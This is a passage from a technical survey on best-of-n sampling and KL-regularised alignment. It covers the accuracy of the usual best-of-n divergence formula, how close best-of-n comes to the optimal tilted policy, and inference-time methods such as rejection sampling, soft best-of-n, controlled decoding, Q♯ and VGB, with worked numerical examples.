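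The formula is accurate when every response likely to win has a reference probability far below 1/n. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses. At n = 100, the formula overestimates the divergence by about 0.0004 nats. The error is still only 0.04 nats at n = 1,000, but it reaches 1.3 nats at n = 10,000 because the true divergence cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are the same response. For 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 100, this bound is 19.8 nats, tens of thousands of times the actual error. The formula may therefore still work well on a prompt where the bound is large. They also prove that when n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is again the reference probability of the best response, the error grows at least as fast as log(nε).

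Gui and colleagues argue that the formula is almost exact in practice, because language models have many possible responses and give each very little probability. This is reasonable for long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003, far below 1/n even for n = 1,000. But a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.12, and the formula would be unreliable even at n = 8. Short factual answers, yes/no replies and translations of simple sentences can easily be this probable.

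Uneven distributions can also cause large errors in the formula. In one of Beirami and colleagues' constructed examples, the best of five responses has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. Until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the best response, best-of-n mostly returns the second best, and its divergence hardly changes. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the true divergence rises from 1.41 to 1.82 nats, while the formula's value rises from 3.62 to 5.91.

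Coarse rewards have a similar effect, even on long answers. Suppose that a checker gives 1 to correct solutions and 0 to the rest, and that 10% of the reference policy's solutions are correct. Best-of-n then only moves probability from the incorrect group to the correct one, so its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at any n. This bound depends on the total probability of the solutions that share the top reward, however rare each one is.

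### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence requires the rank of every response, which is infeasible to obtain for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the probability that the reference model assigns to the response best-of-n returned, which can be computed directly.

They start from a distribution in which the best response has probability ε and every other response is vanishingly rare. On the line from 0 to 1, the best response then occupies a single segment at the right-hand end, and the rest is continuous. The divergence is

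d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]·log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

The factor 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ is the probability that at least one of the n draws is the best response. For any other distribution with the same ε, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. In practice, nobody knows which response is the best possible, so the estimator uses the probability of the winning response instead and averages the result over many runs of best-of-n.

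For the coin, both responses have a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is the same whichever is selected. At n = 4 it is 0.499 nats, between the true divergence of 0.459 and the formula's 0.636. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated examples support the conjecture. Single estimates can vary widely when a rare, high-reward response appears in some sets of n draws but not others.

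They also tried the estimator on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They picked four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions: turning a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describing what a computer motherboard does, naming the capital of France, and giving three tips for staying healthy. One reward was the response's log-likelihood under the model, and the other favoured short responses. They compared the estimator with the proven bound, which they calculated using an estimate of the best response's probability from 100 samples.

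With the log-likelihood reward, two of the prompts, including the one about France, had a highest-reward response that the model was likely to produce. On these, the estimator was very close to the proven bound, while the formula was well above both even at n of about 20. The results with the length reward were similar. The error therefore occurs in a real model, but these results don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose the prompts by hand and a reward for likelihood selects exactly the responses for which the formula is worst. A reward for helpfulness on open-ended questions would probably produce much smaller errors.

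Phan and colleagues have since proposed a different estimator and proved that its average is an upper bound on the divergence. It applies to soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). The estimate is log n minus the entropy of those selection probabilities, so computing it requires rewards but no response probabilities. In their eight-response example, its average over 50,000 sets of candidates closely tracked the exact divergence. They pair it with a second estimator whose average is never above the exact divergence, so the two averages bound the divergence from both sides.

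As β goes to zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. If the n candidates all have different rewards, the new estimate becomes log n, which is worse than the old formula. But ties for the highest reward lower the estimate. For the coin, it averages 0.68 nats at n = 4, slightly above the formula's value. At n = 64 it averages about 0.70, close to the true value of 0.693, while the formula gives 3.17.

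### The effect on reward–KL curves

Each best-of-n point on a reward–KL plot has a reward and a KL divergence. OpenAI's post describes an efficient way to estimate the reward. Researchers draw N samples, with N larger than n, and rank them by proxy reward. The highest-ranked sample in each possible subset of n wins that subset, and the estimate is the average gold reward of the winners. With five samples and n = 2, there are ten pairs. The top-ranked sample wins four pairs, the second wins three, the third wins two and the fourth wins one, so their gold rewards get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is unbiased, and the same samples can be used for every n up to N.

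The formula for the divergence, by contrast, can err only upwards, so it places best-of-n either in the right place or too far to the right. The usual estimate for a trained policy does not have this bias. Published curves that use the formula therefore understate how well best-of-n performs at a given divergence, as Beirami and colleagues point out, which favours the RLHF baseline.

The coin shows how this can mislead. With only two responses, any shift towards the better one is a tilt of the reference policy, so best-of-n lies exactly on the optimal curve. Best-of-4 earns an average reward of 0.94 at 0.459 nats. The formula overstates the divergence, so someone using it would plot best-of-4 at 0.636 nats, where the optimal policy earns 0.99, and wrongly conclude that best-of-4 falls short by 0.05.

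If a published plot shows best-of-n above a trained policy whose reward rises with divergence, correcting the formula can only widen the lead. If the plot shows best-of-n slightly below the policy, the correction could reverse their order, especially when answers are short, rewards are coarse or n is large. For long, open-ended answers with finely graded rewards and n in the hundreds, the correction is probably too small to see.

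All this assumes that best-of-n samples from the same distribution that the study measures drift from. Suppose best-of-n samples at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, but the study measures the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy at temperature 1. The formula then leaves out the divergence that the lower temperature causes. At n = 1, it gives zero even though the sampling and reference distributions differ. The error can therefore favour best-of-n instead.

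## How near best-of-n comes to the exact optimum

Best-of-n reweights the reference policy by rank, while the tilted policy reweights it by an exponential of the reward. How close best-of-n comes to the optimum among policies with the same KL divergence depends on the measure of success. It is exactly optimal for one measure and less than a percentage point short of optimal for win rate. For average reward, it can be anywhere from optimal to far below. All these results assume that the reward model is correct.

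### Best-of-n as a tilted policy

When every response is rare, the best-of-n distribution is

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = n·π_ref(y)·Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = n·π_ref(y)·exp((n−1)·log Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the response's percentile rank under the reference policy. This is a tilted policy with log Q(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n−1) as the KL penalty. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, used the identity to train models that imitate best-of-n. Choosing n therefore amounts to choosing β, which is 1 at n = 2 and 1/15 at n = 16. The ceiling derived earlier for tilted policies also applies, so no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average log-rank than best-of-n.

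The identity is informative because its reward is a simple increasing function of the original reward and is the same for every n. Without these properties, it would prove little, because any policy is the tilted policy for some reward, as the derivation of DPO showed.

The logarithm gives most weight to avoiding bad responses. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises log Q by 2.3, while moving from the 50th to the 100th raises it by only 0.69. The size of the original reward differences has no effect.

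For a real language model, whose responses have positive probabilities, Sessa and colleagues give the exact reward as

log F(y) + [1/(n−1)]·log Σ (F⁻(y)/F(y))ⁱ⁻¹, with i running from 1 to n.

F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The second term corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once. It lies between 0 and (log n)/(n−1), and it makes the reward depend on n. Sessa and colleagues could leave it out of their training with little effect.

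### The policy that maximises win rate

A policy's win rate against the reference policy is the average rank of its responses. Maximising win rate under a KL penalty is therefore the usual problem with Q(y) as the reward, and the solution tilts by the rank itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(c·Q(y))/Z, with c = 1/β.

Gui and colleagues derived this policy for comparison with best-of-n. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) obtains it as the simplest case of an objective that scores a policy by the best of k responses. Since ranks under the reference policy are uniform between 0 and 1, Gui and colleagues could write both of its coordinates in closed form:

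win rate = [(c−1)eᶜ + 1] / [c(eᶜ−1)]

KL = [(c−1)eᶜ + 1] / (eᶜ−1) − log[(eᶜ−1)/c].

Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.193 nats and a win rate of 66.7%. At the same divergence, the optimal policy has c ≈ 2.29 from the KL formula, which gives a win rate of 67.6%. This gap closes as n grows.

| n | KL from reference (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
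| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

At equal KL divergence, the ratio of best-of-n's loss rate to the optimal policy's approaches 1 as n grows, so their win rates don't agree merely because both approach 100%. When c is large, the optimal policy loses about one comparison in c, and its KL divergence is about log c − 1. To match best-of-n's divergence, c must be about n + 1 + 1/(2n). The optimal policy therefore loses about one comparison in n + 1 + 1/(2n), while best-of-n loses one in n + 1.

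Other rank-based methods do noticeably worse. One is rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one passes a reward threshold. By the formulas Beirami and colleagues derive, its win rate is 58.8% at a KL divergence of 0.193 nats and 92.0% at 1.835 nats.

Policies with similar win rates can behave differently. At a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, the optimal policy makes the very best responses about 2.5 times as likely and the very worst about a quarter as likely. Best-of-2 makes the very best responses only twice as likely but almost eliminates the very worst.

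The formulas assume continuous ranks, so they are approximations for a real model. The last column of the table is still a ceiling for any policy on any prompt, because we can turn any policy into a continuous one with the same win rate and KL divergence. On the line from 0 to 1 where each response has its own segment, we spread the policy's probability for each response evenly over that segment. The ceiling applies to the resulting continuous policy, and so to the original. Beirami and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for best-of-n, whose win rate at a given true KL divergence would never exceed the value on the continuous best-of-n curve.

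### A worked example with three responses

The earlier model has three responses, with reference probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. Counting ties as half, their ranks are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. Beirami and colleagues give 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example, which doesn't fit their definition. Calculating average reward also requires the reward values, assumed here to be 0, 1 and 10.

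| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | KL (nats) | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 1.60 |
| Best-of-2 | 9.0% | 72.0% | 19.0% | 0.145 | 62.6% | 2.62 |
| Tilted by rank | 11.6% | 64.5% | 23.9% | 0.145 | 63.2% | 3.03 |
| Tilted by reward | 21.4% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 0.145 | 60.6% | 3.42 |

The policy tilted by rank gives the best response 25% more often than best-of-2 does, but its win rate is only 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap is small because, by the shortfall identity, two policies with the same divergence from the reference differ in win rate by β times the KL divergence between them, which here is 0.44 × 0.0126, or 0.0055. Beirami and colleagues plotted the whole range of n and β for this model and found that the curves of win rate against KL divergence almost coincide, even though the policies can be very different.

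The usual tilted policy has the highest average reward of the three policies, and best-of-2 has the lowest, with only 56% of the largest possible gain over the reference policy. However, best-of-2's win rate is two points higher than the usual tilted policy's. All three policies use the same correct reward and have the same KL divergence, so which one looks better depends only on the metric.

Changing the middle response's reward from 1 to about 7.5 makes the usual tilted policy, with β ≈ 5.4, exactly match the best-of-2 distribution. Best-of-2 leaves so much probability on the middle response that it is optimal only if that response is nearly as good as the best one.

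### How much average reward best-of-n gives up

Balasundaram and Rameshwar worked out exactly when best-of-n and the usual tilted policy coincide. If the reference policy's rewards vary continuously, so that two independent draws almost never score the same, the distributions are identical if and only if, for some maximum reward b, those rewards satisfy

P(reward ≤ l) = exp[(l − b)/(β(n−1))] for every l up to b.

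The rewards must therefore have an exponential tail below a maximum. Solving for the reward gives b + β(n−1)·log Q(y), which is the log-rank reward shifted and rescaled.

The theorem doesn't cover discrete models, where two draws can be the same response. In these models, rewards that follow the logarithmic pattern make the two policies close but not identical, though other rewards can make them coincide, as in the three-response example. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the logarithmic pattern, best-of-n's divergence from the tilted policy is about n/(8(n−2)d²) when n is at least 4. With 100 responses and n = 10, that is about 0.00002 nats.

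Few reward models are likely to have this distribution of scores. For other distributions, we can calculate how far best-of-n falls short of the optimum from the standard formulas for the expected maximum of n draws and for the tilted policy. The table shows best-of-n's gain in average reward as a share of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence.

| Distribution of rewards under the reference policy | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
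|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail below a maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Exponential tail above a minimum | 66% | 72% | 80% |

Best-of-n falls further short of the optimum when a few responses are far better than the rest. Tilting by reward can make those responses many times more likely at a modest overall divergence, but best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely.

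Normally distributed rewards also show that best-of-n can lie above the RLHF policy on a plot of win rate against KL divergence even if training found the exact optimum. Tilting by a normally distributed reward shifts the rewards upwards, and the win rate is the standard normal cumulative probability at √KL. At best-of-16's divergence of 1.835 nats, this gives 91.2%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. At best-of-2's divergence, the tilted policy has a slightly higher win rate, 67.0% against 66.7%.

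*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards with still heavier upper tails, which fall more slowly than any exponential. For these rewards, a KL budget no longer limits average reward, so there is no finite optimum to compare best-of-n with.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above T is exp(−√T) under the reference policy. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to about 0.1% takes at most 0.1 nats of KL divergence and adds about 10 to the average reward. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to about 0.01% also takes at most 0.1 nats, but adds about 100. No policy is optimal at this budget, because higher thresholds allow gains without limit. These changes barely affect win rate.

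Best-of-n still gives finite gains in this example, raising the average reward by 1.5 at n = 2 and 11 at n = 16. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for tails of the form exp(−T^θ), its average reward grows at most as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). They propose limiting a Rényi divergence instead of KL, which does bound the reward. A real model with a cap on response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum, but that maximum may be far above any reward found by sampling.

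### Which measure is appropriate

Gui and colleagues favour win rate because comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. Any increasing transformation of the reward fits such data equally well, but the choice of transformation can change which policy has the higher average reward. They accept that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have a meaningful scale, because it treats narrow and large wins the same.

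Their argument is weaker if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under that model, differences in reward determine how consistently people prefer one response to another, so enough comparisons reveal the size of the differences. The win rate from human judges also differs slightly from the one in the theorems. It is the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where y comes from the policy and y′ from the reference, so a response that is only slightly better wins only slightly more than half the time. This measure behaves like average reward when all the differences are small, and like win rate by rank when they are large. The exact results for either measure are therefore unlikely to hold precisely for human judgements.

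With pass/fail rewards, best-of-n is exactly optimal for both average reward and win rate at its true KL divergence. Both measures rise with the probability of passing, and best-of-n, like tilting, only moves probability from the group of failing responses to the group of passing ones. When the reward model contains errors, however, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds best-of-n optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate but suboptimal for average reward.

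### Equivalence for very long responses

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the usual tilted policy become equivalent in the limit of long responses, even when measured by average reward. They assume that a response is m tokens drawn independently from one distribution p, and that its reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The KL budget is δ nats per token, and n = exp(mδ), so log n equals the total budget.

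Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token occurs. By Sanov's theorem, the reference policy produces token frequencies φ with probability roughly exp(−m·KL(φ‖p)). The exp(mδ) draws will almost certainly include frequencies with divergence below δ but not those with divergence above it. Best-of-n therefore returns a response whose reward is nearly the highest possible for frequencies with divergence at most δ from p. Maximising the reward under that limit is the KL-constrained problem for a single token, whose solution is the tilted token distribution.

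The rewards per token thus converge. The lemma described earlier, which converts a small gap in reward into a small divergence, then gives

(1/m)·KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π*) → 0 as m grows.

For example, suppose each of 100 tokens is good with probability 0.5 and the reward is the number of good tokens. A budget of 0.1 nats per token gives 10 nats in total, so n is e^10, or about 22,000. The tilted policy then averages 72.0 good tokens and best-of-n averages 69.9. Part of this gap arises because best-of-n uses only about 8.9 of the 10 nats. At 8.9 nats, the tilted policy would average 70.8.

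The divergence of best-of-n from the 10-nat tilted policy is about 0.9 nats, or 0.009 per token. By the theorem, the per-token divergence tends to zero as responses get longer, but the total can keep growing. In this example, the total grows by about 2.3 nats for every hundredfold increase in length, because the number of good tokens varies much less under best-of-n than under the tilted policy. At 100 tokens, the standard deviation of that number is about 1.4 under best-of-n and 4.5 under the tilted policy.

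The difference matters most for rare failures. The tilted policy produces 65 or fewer good tokens about 7% of the time. Best-of-n does so only if all 22,000 draws are that poor, which happens about three times in a billion. The probability that every draw is bad falls much faster than exponentially in m. Yang and colleagues' conjecture that the two methods' unusual outcomes become rare at the same exponential rate in the limit therefore cannot hold for bad outcomes.

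Best-of-n also makes tokens depend on one another. In a two-token example from the same paper, the highest-reward token has a reference probability of 20%, and best-of-2 raises this to 33.4% at each position. Both tokens are the highest-reward token 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% if they were still independent, because one such token is often enough for a response to win.

### Extending the result to dependent tokens

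Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem in 2026 to Markov sequences, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens (the context). Each transition from one context to the next has its own reward, and the response's reward is the sum. The optimal policy weights each possible next token by its immediate reward and the likely reward from the new context over the rest of the response. The proof is similar but counts transitions instead of single tokens. With n = exp(mδ), the per-token divergence again goes to zero.

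This removes independence, the least realistic assumption, but the limit is still far from practice. The theorem requires every context to be reachable from every other, and the argument relies on responses long enough for the transition frequencies to settle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of eight tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ contexts, and a real response visits almost none of them more than once.

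Rewards that add up over adjacent contexts suit objectives such as penalising repetition. Neither theorem covers a typical RLHF reward model, which scores the finished response as a whole and can rate an otherwise good answer poorly because of one false statement.

### What the limit implies at practical values of n

The number of samples required is another obstacle. At 0.05 nats per token, matching the budget takes about 22,000 samples for a 200-token response and about 485 million for a 400-token response. If n stays fixed while responses get longer, the budget per token shrinks toward zero and the theorem no longer gives a useful comparison. A sum of many independent token rewards is also approximately normal, so the normal row of the earlier table applies, and best-of-16 would achieve about 92% of the possible gain in average reward at any response length.

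Mroueh offers a guarantee for finite n. If rewards lie between −M and M and the KL budget is K = log n, then

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π*) ≤ √(2π)·(M/β)·(exp(2M/β) − 1)·exp(−K/2).

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but β also has to fall to use the larger budget. The tilted policy's divergence can't exceed 2M/β, so exp(2M/β) is at least n, and the bound loosens overall. It is at least 0.61 nats at n = 2 and 13 nats at n = 16, so it can't show that the two policies are close at the values of n people use.

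Numerical evidence is more encouraging but depends on the choice of rewards. Yang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the tilted policy on randomly generated distributions over single outcomes. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

In their set-up, the reward is the logarithm of a second random distribution. If that distribution comes from rescaling uniform random numbers, the rewards have almost exactly the exponential lower tail for which the two policies coincide. With normally distributed rewards, the divergence at n = 1,000 would be about 0.67 nats. How close best-of-n comes to the maximum average reward therefore depends on how a model's reward scores are distributed, which researchers can estimate by scoring many responses to each prompt.

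## Inference-time methods that aim at the exact optimum

Unlike best-of-n, several inference-time methods aim to sample from the tilted policy itself, which is also the benchmark for judging them. Their main obstacle is the normalising sum Z.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids Z altogether. Suppose no response has a reward above r_max. The method draws a response y from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

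exp([r(y) − r_max]/β).

Rejection sampling draws a response y from π_ref and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the maximum reward. If it rejects y, it draws again. Each attempt draws and accepts y with probability π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every response, so accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly.

Summed over all responses, the probability that an attempt succeeds is Z·exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z. If some response attains r_max, tilting multiplies that response's probability by this same number. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this factor the sequence-level coverage coefficient in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

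For the coin with β = 1, the method needs 2.718/1.859 ≈ 1.46 draws on average. In the earlier variant where the better response has a reference probability of 1% and the same 73.1% target, it needs 73.

The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the reference is an average log-ratio, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio. Rejection sampling therefore needs at least exp(KL) draws on average, which is about 22,000 for a KL of 10 nats. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which proposes a χ²-regularised alternative for imperfect rewards, puts the number of draws at about exp(R_max/β) for rewards between 0 and R_max. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 485 million. Rejection sampling needs this many draws only when the best responses are extremely rare. If 1% of the reference policy's responses earn the maximum reward, it needs at most 100 draws on average, however small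 β is.

The method also needs a valid ceiling on the reward. Overestimating r_max by β leaves the output exact but multiplies the expected number of draws by e, and many reward models have no known ceiling. Practical versions therefore limit the number of attempts. The version in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) stops after N rejections and returns a fresh draw from the reference policy. In the 73-draw example, a limit of 100 attempts accepts nothing 25% of the time, which lowers the overall frequency of the better response from 73% to 55%. The bound in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* has one term for this error, which falls exponentially with N, and another for setting the ceiling too low, which extra attempts cannot remove.

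### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns response i with probability

exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/β).

The sum in the denominator, divided by n, estimates Z. As n grows, the estimate converges to Z and the output distribution converges to the tilted policy. Jiao and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards and show that the limit is the RLHF optimum with the same β.

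*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a rate for finite n:

KL(π*‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + C²/n),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. The coin has C² = 0.214 at β = 1, which gives the following values.

| n | Probability of the better response | KL(π*‖π_soft), nats | Bound |
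|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 61.6% | 0.030 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| 16 | 71.9% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| Tilted policy | 73.1% | 0 | |

For the coin, the KL divergence falls roughly fourfold when n doubles, which is a rate of 1/n². This is because the error in each probability shrinks like 1/n, and for small errors KL divergence is proportional to their square. This result contradicts the paper's argument that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general, which uses a two-outcome example as proof. The upper bound still holds, but it can be very pessimistic.

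The bound also averages over the tilted policy's responses, whereas a policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is β times the divergence averaged over its own responses. The theorem therefore does not directly limit the shortfall, although when one divergence is small, the other usually is too. Under a separate result for rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n loses at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the tilted policy's expected reward, where M is exp(1/β)/Z − 1. When the highest reward is exactly 1, M is one less than the expected number of draws in rejection sampling, so both methods need many draws on the same problems. In the 73-draw example, soft best-of-73 gives the better response about 43% of the time, well short of the target of 73%.

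In best-of-n, n determines both how strongly the method optimises and how much compute it uses. Soft best-of-n separates the two, with β setting the target policy and n setting how closely the method approaches it. For a fixed n, raising β from near zero moves the method from ordinary best-of-n towards the reference policy.

The three-response example in the soft best-of-n paper shows why this separation helps. The responses have rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, and reference probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%. Best-of-2 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145 at a divergence of 0.084 nats, but the tilted policy at the same divergence reaches 0.174. Best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is about 50. Soft best-of-n can approach the curve at small divergences by drawing more candidates and choosing among them more randomly.

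Aggressive tilting still requires many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees that n samples give a divergence of at most 0.1 nats from the tilted policy whenever β is at least 1/log(1 + 0.4n). This covers values of β down to 0.5 with 16 samples, and only down to 0.17 with 1,000.

### Tilting one token at a time

Rejection sampling and soft best-of-n both wait for complete responses before using the reward. A method that could foresee the reward could steer each token instead. Define the value of a prefix, the part of the response written so far, as

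V(prefix) = E over completions from π_ref of [exp(r(y)/β)].

The tilted policy's probability for the next token is then the reference policy's probability multiplied by V(prefix + token)/V(prefix). Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response cancels every intermediate value and leaves π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where exp(r(y)/β) is the value of the finished response and Z is the value of the empty prefix. This is exactly the tilted policy.

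Rejection sampling one token at a time can take far fewer draws than rejecting whole responses. In the earlier example of 100 good or bad tokens, each token behaves like the coin when β = 1. Sampling token by token then takes about 146 token draws in total, while rejecting whole responses takes 1.46¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, complete responses on average. However, computing V for a real model means averaging over all possible completions, which is as hard as the original problem.

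### Controlled decoding and its value function

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) keep the language model frozen and train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict from a partial response the reward of the completed one. At each step, controlled decoding multiplies the model's probability for each possible token by exp(score/β) and rescales the results.

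They trained the scorer in two ways. One, adapted from the earlier method FUDGE, lets the reference model finish each response and fits the scorer to the final reward. The other, CD-Q, fits the score of each prefix to the average score of its possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from existing responses written by any model.

In both cases the score estimates the expected reward, E[r], whereas the exact tilt requires β·log E[exp(r/β)]. When β is large, the two scores differ by about the variance of the reward divided by 2β. Controlled decoding therefore undervalues prefixes that usually end badly but sometimes end very well. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that weighs expected reward against KL divergence separately at every token, and note that this is more restrictive than the usual objective over whole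 responses.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which controlled decoding earns far less than the tilted policy. The first choice is between two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. If the reference policy takes each branch half the time and β is 0.1, controlled decoding goes right only 38% of the time and earns 0.44 on average, while the tilted policy goes right 99.8% of the time and earns almost 1. Lowering β to 0.01 should increase the reward, but controlled decoding then goes right only 0.7% of the time and its average falls to 0.11.

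Zhou and colleagues instead train a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from each prefix, and can use that distribution to calculate the correct score for any β. They also collect training data from the guided policy as it improves, because a scorer trained only on the reference policy's prefixes may be unreliable on others. Their 1-billion-parameter scorer guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems, with one response per problem, and KL divergence from the reference policy.

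| Test and reference model | Reference accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% (KL 6.39) | 78.4% (KL 2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% (KL 7.43) | 85.1% (KL 3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% (KL 15.27) | 27.1% (KL 7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% (KL 26.8) | 46.7% (KL 8.69) |

Q♯ is slightly more accurate in every row, but its main advantage is a much smaller divergence. The two methods also differ in how they collect data and fit the scorer, so the correct value formula may not account for the whole difference.

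### How errors in a learned value add up

Even a scorer meant to estimate the correct value will make errors, and these can compound during generation. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where the target is the reference policy conditioned on never producing c. Suppose the scorer overestimates the value by 10% whenever the latest token is a. Each token is then a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. Over 100 tokens, the expected number of a's rises by 2.4, about half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 tokens it rises by 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the two distributions barely overlap.

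In another of their examples, the scorer is accurate but lags by one token, so it gives every possible next token the same score. The sampler then reproduces the reference policy.

Their remedy, VGB, can delete tokens. At each step it either adds a token, with probability proportional to the reference probability times the new prefix's score, or removes the last one, with probability proportional to the current prefix's score. Later scores can therefore lead the sampler to undo a bad choice. If the rewards of finished responses are exact, errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the process takes but not the long-run relative frequencies of finished responses. If the scores are within a constant factor of their true values, the number of steps the analysed version needs grows roughly as the cube of the response length.

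In the three-token task with a trained scorer, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than tokenwise sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in matching the target distribution of test lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for tokenwise sampling. VGB generally used more computation than tokenwise sampling.

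### Blockwise best-of-k

Mudgal and colleagues also use the prefix scorer for blockwise best-of-k, which draws k continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the response ends. If one block covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n with the prefix scorer as the reward model.

Each block can add up to log k − (k−1)/k nats of divergence, so the divergence of an L-token response is at most that amount times L/M, rounded up. For three blocks with k = 6, the bound is 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-50, so a small k can optimise as strongly as a much larger n. When the reward was response length, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with k = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and estimated divergence. Blockwise selection can also show the user each block as soon as it is chosen,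 while best-of-n has to finish all n responses first.

The example with 100 good or bad tokens is an ideal case for blockwise selection. Choosing the better of two draws at every token gives 75 good tokens on average, and best-of-n over complete responses would need more than a million draws to match that. Blockwise selection also lies exactly on the optimal reward–KL curve here, because each token is either good or bad and contributes separately to the reward.

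Neither condition holds for ordinary text. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that blockwise selection does not solve the usual KL-regularised problem, and say they adopted it because best-of-n performs well in practice. In their dialogue experiments, smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same estimated divergence, and blockwise selection did not match best-of-n. Their scorers predicted human preferences on test data about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that best-of-n used.

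### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to make rejection sampling more efficient. They work mainly with diffusion models, which produce an output by refining it over many steps, but the method also applies to models that generate one token at a time.

Exact rejection sampling at each step accepts a proposal with probability exp(v − B), where v is the logarithm of the proposal's estimated value and B is an upper bound on v across all states. If v is far below B for most proposals, the method rejects nearly all of them. Madhow and colleagues replace B with a learned baseline for the current state, which proposals exceed with probability at most δ. Their method always accepts proposals above the baseline.

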